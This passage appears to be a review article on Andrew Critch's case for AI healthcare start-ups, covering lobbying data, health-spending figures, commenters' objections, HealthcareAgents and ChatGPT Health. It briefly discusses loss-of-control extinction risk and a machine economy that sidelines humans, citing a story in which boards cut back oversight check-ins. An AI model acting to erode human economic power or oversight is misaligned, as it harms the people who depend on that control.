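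Licensed professionals have a clearer reason to support these laws, since their jobs depend on them. But Bouvette, Beveridge and colleagues (2025), in *A 10-year comparative analysis of medical and surgical specialty lobbying*, found that American doctors' organizations spent less on lobbying over the decade, even as the health sector spent more. After inflation, the organizations' yearly spending fell from $70.7 million in 2014 to $59.0 million in 2023, while the sector's total rose from $627 million to $745 million. Their share dropped from about 11% to 8%. Bouvette and colleagues also warn that doctors' interests and the public's can differ, for instance when doctors resist letting other clinicians do more. Laws that protect jobs can also make care scarcer and more expensive.

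The larger problem is that laws like the one in Illinois cover the wrong industries. To keep humans involved in the machine economy, governments would have to reserve jobs for people in mining, construction, freight and electricity. Hospitals have little reason to lobby for that, because it would raise the price of their buildings, supplies and power. Even with such rules, competition could reduce the human role to signing off on whatever the machines produced, much as the boards in Critch's 2021 story cut back their check-ins to keep up with rivals.

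### Where the power would come from

RobertM asked how humanity could sustain regulatory capture with no economic, political or military power to enforce it. Critch answered that it couldn't, and that almost by definition, people must keep some economic or political power over machines to avoid extinction. He wants to preserve the power people already have, such as their influence as the final consumers in the healthy parts of healthcare. He expected much of the work to come from industry, through products and lobbying, and thought industry's work would matter more than purely technical research or legislation.

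Under Critch's plan, industries that serve people have to build their position while people still have wages, votes and property, and then keep it. But consumers have influence only while they have money. CMS estimates that households paid for 28% of American health spending in 2024, private businesses for 18%, the federal government for 31%, and state and local governments for 16%. Wages support much of this spending through household budgets, employers' insurance plans and taxes. Without wages, most of the money would have to come from taxes on the owners of machines, and healthcare would depend on people already having the power it was supposed to give them.

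Another commenter expected industries run by AI to take all the resources, leaving nothing for healthcare even if people still ran it. Someone pointed out that Critch classifies an industry by whom it serves, not by who runs it, and the commenter admitted misunderstanding the post. But the worry about resources still applies, because factories that serve only other machines could outbid even an AI-run hospital for land, electricity and computer chips.

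A third commenter thought that machines can multiply so quickly that anything specific to humans would soon become a tiny, easily ignored part of the economy, however one divides it up. People would survive only if powerful machines, or whoever directed them, chose to share the benefits of that growth. The commenter added that machines need something like healthcare too, and that people who could copy their minds into computers would hardly need doctors.

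Healthcare's share of the American economy is currently rising, from 17.7% in 2023 to 18.0% in 2024, according to CMS's *National Health Expenditures 2024 Highlights*. CMS projects that health spending will grow by an average of 5.8% a year from 2024 to 2033, but assumes that GDP will grow by only 4.3%. Suppose instead that health spending grew by 5.8% a year while the rest of the economy doubled every year. After ten years, healthcare would be 76% larger and patients might be getting better care than ever, but healthcare's share of the economy would have fallen from 18% to about 0.04%.

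Critch would have to answer that human industries can share in the machine economy's faster growth, which is why he wants them to secure gains from AI early. AI could make healthcare much more productive, but the number of people limits demand for healthcare, whereas the machine economy has no such limit. To keep pace, health companies would probably have to invest in the machine economy, and their commercial interests would then shift towards it.

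### How complete the case is

One reader offered to bet strongly that a flaw would emerge once Critch made the plan concrete, and called the balance between industries that serve people and industries that serve AI "a suspiciously high level of abstraction." The reader didn't say what the flaw would be, but the most likely one is in the lobbying step. Critch doesn't name a law that he wants health companies to support, and the laws in their interest mostly concern healthcare, while the danger he describes is in other industries.

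A later review on LessWrong was harsher. The reviewer had not believed the theory of change when the post appeared and still didn't. The reviewer thought the post never really made a full case for it and probably convinced nobody to work on the problem for the right reasons, but acknowledged that it might convey Critch's perspective well and that people might end up worrying about these risks in five to ten years. The criticism of the argument is fair, but Critch presents the post as an account of his own motives, and a person can reasonably choose a career based on a case that wouldn't persuade a sceptic.

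Another commenter asked what the 15% of futures in which humanity survives would look like, and whether people in them eventually build a superintelligence that shares their values, but got no answer. RobertM suspected that even success would leave people with little more than the Earth "as a retirement home," but wasn't sure whether Critch intended that. A different commenter hoped that some people would merge with machines to keep up with AI, while the unenhanced majority lived much like wards of the state. Healthcare companies would have to do different things to bring about these futures. People in a retirement home need someone to keep paying for their care, while people who are to govern the machine economy need to own a large share of it. Critch doesn't say which of these his plan should achieve.

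## Why healthcare, and what Critch's company does

Critch's plan would work much the same way for any industry that serves people rather than machines, and he urges readers to start businesses in all of them. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, he calls healthcare his favourite. Good healthcare gives people more healthy years, and he thinks it is a good place to work out what alignment means in practice. It is also unlikely to alarm rival countries, it rests on a concept he finds technically interesting, and he has a company in the field. He also considers healthcare highly tractable for AI, meaning that effort there should produce results. He doesn't mind if only some of these bets succeed.

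### Reasons that would hold without a risk of extinction

Health economists usually count healthy years in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, which they use to compare treatments. A year in full health counts as 1, a year in poorer health as less, and death as 0. A treatment that gives someone four extra years at a quality of 0.75 yields three QALYs. So does one that raises a patient's quality of life from 0.5 to 0.8 for ten years.

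QALYs would be a reason to work in healthcare even if humanity were safe from extinction, and Critch's forecast makes this reason weaker. If there is an 85% chance that everyone will be dead by 2050, any healthy year that a treatment would add after that date is worth only 15% of its usual value. This matters most for life extension. Critch hopes his company can start making progress on it between 2027 and 2030, but most of the benefit would come decades later. QALYs also don't clearly favour healthcare over agriculture, since people need food to have any healthy years. Critch would need to show that a new health company adds more QALYs than a new farming company, and he doesn't compare them.

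One of Critch's reasons for working in healthcare is his own company. He thinks it can help with patient advocacy and diagnosis on a large scale, and says that his cofounders, Jaan Tallinn and Nick Hay, have thought about AI's effects on humanity for well over a decade. That may be a good reason for him, but it gives other founders little reason to choose healthcare over education or farming.

### Reasons that bear on extinction

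Critch thinks healthcare forces developers to decide what it means for AI to take care of people while respecting their autonomy and informed consent. Informed consent means that a patient agrees to a treatment after learning what it involves, its risks and the alternatives. Suppose a patient refuses chemotherapy that would probably extend her life. An AI that only maximized her quality-adjusted life years would press her to accept it, while an AI that only followed instructions might never check whether she understood the odds. A good doctor would make sure she understood them and then respect her decision, and developers who want AI to do the same have to specify what that requires.

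OpenAI has since tried to do this. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), more than 260 physicians gave feedback on its models' answers over 600,000 times in two years. The company also tests its models on HealthBench, which scores answers against physician-written criteria for safety, clarity, respect for individual circumstances and whether the AI sends people to a doctor when it should. This supports Critch's view that medicine is a practical place to define good behaviour for AI. But this work helps mainly with systems that deal with patients. The owner of an automated mine would have no reason to adopt a hospital's standards of consent, so it does little about industrial dehumanization.

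Critch's geopolitical reason is more directly connected to extinction, because he lists armed conflict among the ways people could die out. If the United States or China developed much better healthcare, he expects the other would not be too worried. Much better education or entertainment would be more alarming because a government could use either for propaganda. He considers agriculture relatively safe too, so this reason favours healthcare over only some of the alternatives. The argument also depends on the kind of health technology, because a tool that organizes medical records threatens nobody, but AI that is good at designing drugs could also help someone design a pathogen.

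One commenter also argued for medical AI on the grounds that its makers want to preserve lives, while the makers of military AI generally want to destroy them. If AI keeps its creators' values, medical AI should be less dangerous. The argument would be more convincing if developers built medical AI separately. ChatGPT Health comes from OpenAI, which makes general-purpose models, so its values depend largely on how the company trains those models for everything else.

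### Health from cells to civilizations

Critch's most speculative reason is that health means something similar at many scales. He thinks healthy cells, organs, people, families, businesses and countries all sustain themselves, live in harmony with others and have boundaries that are flexible but still work. He hopes that over the next few years, neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit logical rules, will help researchers define these features precisely enough to guide humanity's survival.

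Critch's model is the immune system, in which huge numbers of cells protect the body without central control. They have to attack infections strongly enough to stop them spreading, but not so strongly that they damage healthy tissue and cause autoimmune disease. Critch sees a parallel with a world in which many people and institutions must protect themselves without a single authority in charge. His company calls its version of this idea "artificial general healthcare," meaning technology that could repair damage to cells, organs, people and perhaps even groups. The company suggests that the theory needed to treat autoimmune disorders may resemble the theory needed to heal social and political conflicts.

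The commenter who noted that machines also need something like healthcare raised a serious objection to this broad idea of health, because the companies in Critch's production web sustain themselves, cooperate with one another and defend their boundaries. By Critch's three criteria, that economy could be healthy while everyone outside it died. A theory of health would protect people only if it also specified whose health counts, which is a question about values that we can't answer with immunology.

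The same commenter also argued that people who could copy their minds into computers would hardly need doctors. Nobody can do this yet, so the point doesn't affect a health company in the next few years. In the longer run, such copying would undermine both Critch's choice of industry and his division of the economy. People living on computers would need electricity, chips and buildings, just as AI systems do, so a power company could serve both. They would no longer need a separate human economy, but they would still have to compete with machines for those resources.

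Another commenter, who was working on mental health, thought it suited Critch's aims better than physical health. They argued that treatment would show results sooner and that emotionally secure leaders would cooperate more easily, which might resolve conflicts such as those over AI. Mental health care also seems more relevant to the attitudes Critch worries about, such as contempt for humanity or a willingness to die for an artificial partner. But the commenter offered no evidence that therapy changes these attitudes or makes governments cooperate, and the leaders who most need to cooperate may not want therapy. Someone else pointed out that Critch's company helps patients and doctors exchange information, which could be useful for either kind of health.

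### What HealthcareAgents does

Critch described the service when a commenter said the company's website was too vague. A patient hires HealthcareAgents to collect their medical records in one place and research a question about their health. The company also suggests questions for them to ask at a doctor's appointment, based on the research. Its staff build and use their own AI tools as they work, but they don't train AI on sensitive patient data. Afterwards the patient can delete their data from the company's systems, or come back for more research or other help. Critch compared the company to PicnicHealth, which he said matches patients with clinical trials, whereas HealthcareAgents does more general research and advocacy.

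HealthcareAgents is a trading name of Encultured AI, which started by making video-game environments for AI research. LessWrong's *Encultured AI* describes the company as a for-profit public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits. That gives Critch some room to put his aims ahead of profit, though investors can decline to invest more.

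Encultured AI was still seeking clients for its health services in March 2026, when its *Client waitlist form for patients & clinicians interested in AI-assisted healthcare* was online. The form offers advocacy for patients and support for clinicians, mostly in the United States, and lists seven names that the company was trying out in advertisements, including HealthcareAgents, BayesMed and CureWith. In an undated job application form, HealthcareAgents calls itself "still a small start-up" and gives Berkeley as its main office. Neither form includes the number of patients the company has helped.

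Critch's website now lists theMultiplicity.ai beside Encultured AI and HealthcareAgents, and describes being chief executive and cofounder of all three as one full-time job. G2's *theMultiplicity.ai*, a software directory entry, says that users ask a question once and receive combined answers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI models. The service summarizes where the answers agree and differ, and can rank options and make estimates. Plans start at $5 a month after a free trial. This is a general research tool, so it doesn't belong to the human economy as clearly as HealthcareAgents does. Listing it doesn't mean that the health work has ended.

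### Large AI developers enter healthcare

In January 2026, OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, a product much like Critch's. It lets users connect their medical records and data from apps such as Apple Health, so that the answers take their history into account. OpenAI said that more than 230 million people were already asking ChatGPT about health and wellness every week. It says the product should support doctors, not replace them, and is not for diagnosis or treatment.

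| | HealthcareAgents, as Critch described it | ChatGPT Health, at its announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Medical records | The company collects them for the patient | The user uploads them or connects them through b.well, a health data company |
| Health questions | The company researches them with AI tools | The user asks the chatbot |
| Appointments | The company suggests questions for the doctor | The chatbot helps the user prepare |
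| Training AI | No training on sensitive patient data | No training of OpenAI's foundation models on health conversations |
| Control of data | The patient can delete it | The user can delete the chatbot's health memories and disconnect records |

OpenAI first offered Health in ChatGPT to a small group of users. On 23 July, *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a wider launch in the United States. OpenAI also has a separate product for healthcare organizations, ChatGPT for Healthcare. In November, it added agents that can do work for staff by operating medical software (*More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare*).

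Other companies are competing for the same patients. Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026) described a race among big technology companies and start-ups, and noted that Google had formed its own partnership with b.well in October 2025. Health companies are competing too. CMS's *Doctronic* describes an app that gathers a patient's records from across the country, points out overdue screenings and vaccines, and answers questions for free at any hour. Patients can also see a licensed Doctronic physician, who can read the same records.

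This competition supports Critch's claim that healthcare is a tractable use of AI. It also makes it harder for a small start-up to make a difference, because OpenAI can offer much of the same help to its existing users.

ChatGPT Health is part of the human economy by Critch's definition, because patients use it. But his plan depends on companies that would lose their business if people died. A hospital would lose all its patients, whereas OpenAI could still sell its models to automated mines and factories. OpenAI's health product gives it another reason to want living customers, though a weaker one than a hospital has. Money that patients or insurers pay a general AI company can also fund more powerful general AI, as can the fees that health start-ups pay to use its models.

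Montori (2025), a physician, has a different worry about Big Tech. He defines care as one human setting out to solve another's problem, and argues that technology companies wrongly treat it as an information problem, and so process patients' data instead of caring for them. He accepts that information technology could help provide careful and kind healthcare for everyone, but only if governments outlawed the companies' exploitative practices. His criticism applies partly to HealthcareAgents, which also works mainly with records and research, though its clients get help from people as well as software.

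Large developers are therefore likely to improve the services people receive without doing much to build the independent health industry that Critch hopes will lobby for humanity. A company such as Doctronic fits his plan better because it combines AI with doctors and depends on patients.

### Why Critch doesn't work full time on AI control

Critch expected readers to ask why he doesn't work full time with AI labs or governments, given that he sees a 35% chance of extinction through loss of control and expects that danger to come first. He gives five reasons:

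- The question ignores most of the human economy, which he considers a warning sign in itself.
- He still spends 1 to 1.5 working days a week on the control problem, writing, advocating and supporting philanthropy, partly through his work at UC Berkeley.
- He thinks he is good at anticipating technology, so he should prepare for problems that may not become obvious for another five to ten years.
- He would find it rewarding to help people with their health even if humanity later died out.
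- He wants more ambitious, morally driven people to build businesses, because industry does much to drive the world.

The first reason has weakened since 2024, because someone who wants to bring AI to patients can now do it at OpenAI. The third is hard to reconcile with Critch's own timetable. He said human industries had about five years to secure their share of the gains from AI, and more than two of those years have passed. A company that prepares for the 2030s may therefore grow too late to help. The pleasure of helping patients is a good reason to do the work, but it doesn't affect whether the work makes extinction less likely.

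Critch also has a commercial interest in persuading readers, because he runs the company he describes and would benefit if they invested in it, joined it or became its clients. He is open about this, and readers can judge his arguments about consent or rivalry with China without trusting him. They have much less evidence for judging his claim that HealthcareAgents can make a real difference to people's health. Figures on how many patients the company has helped, and whether their health improved, would make that claim much easier to believe.
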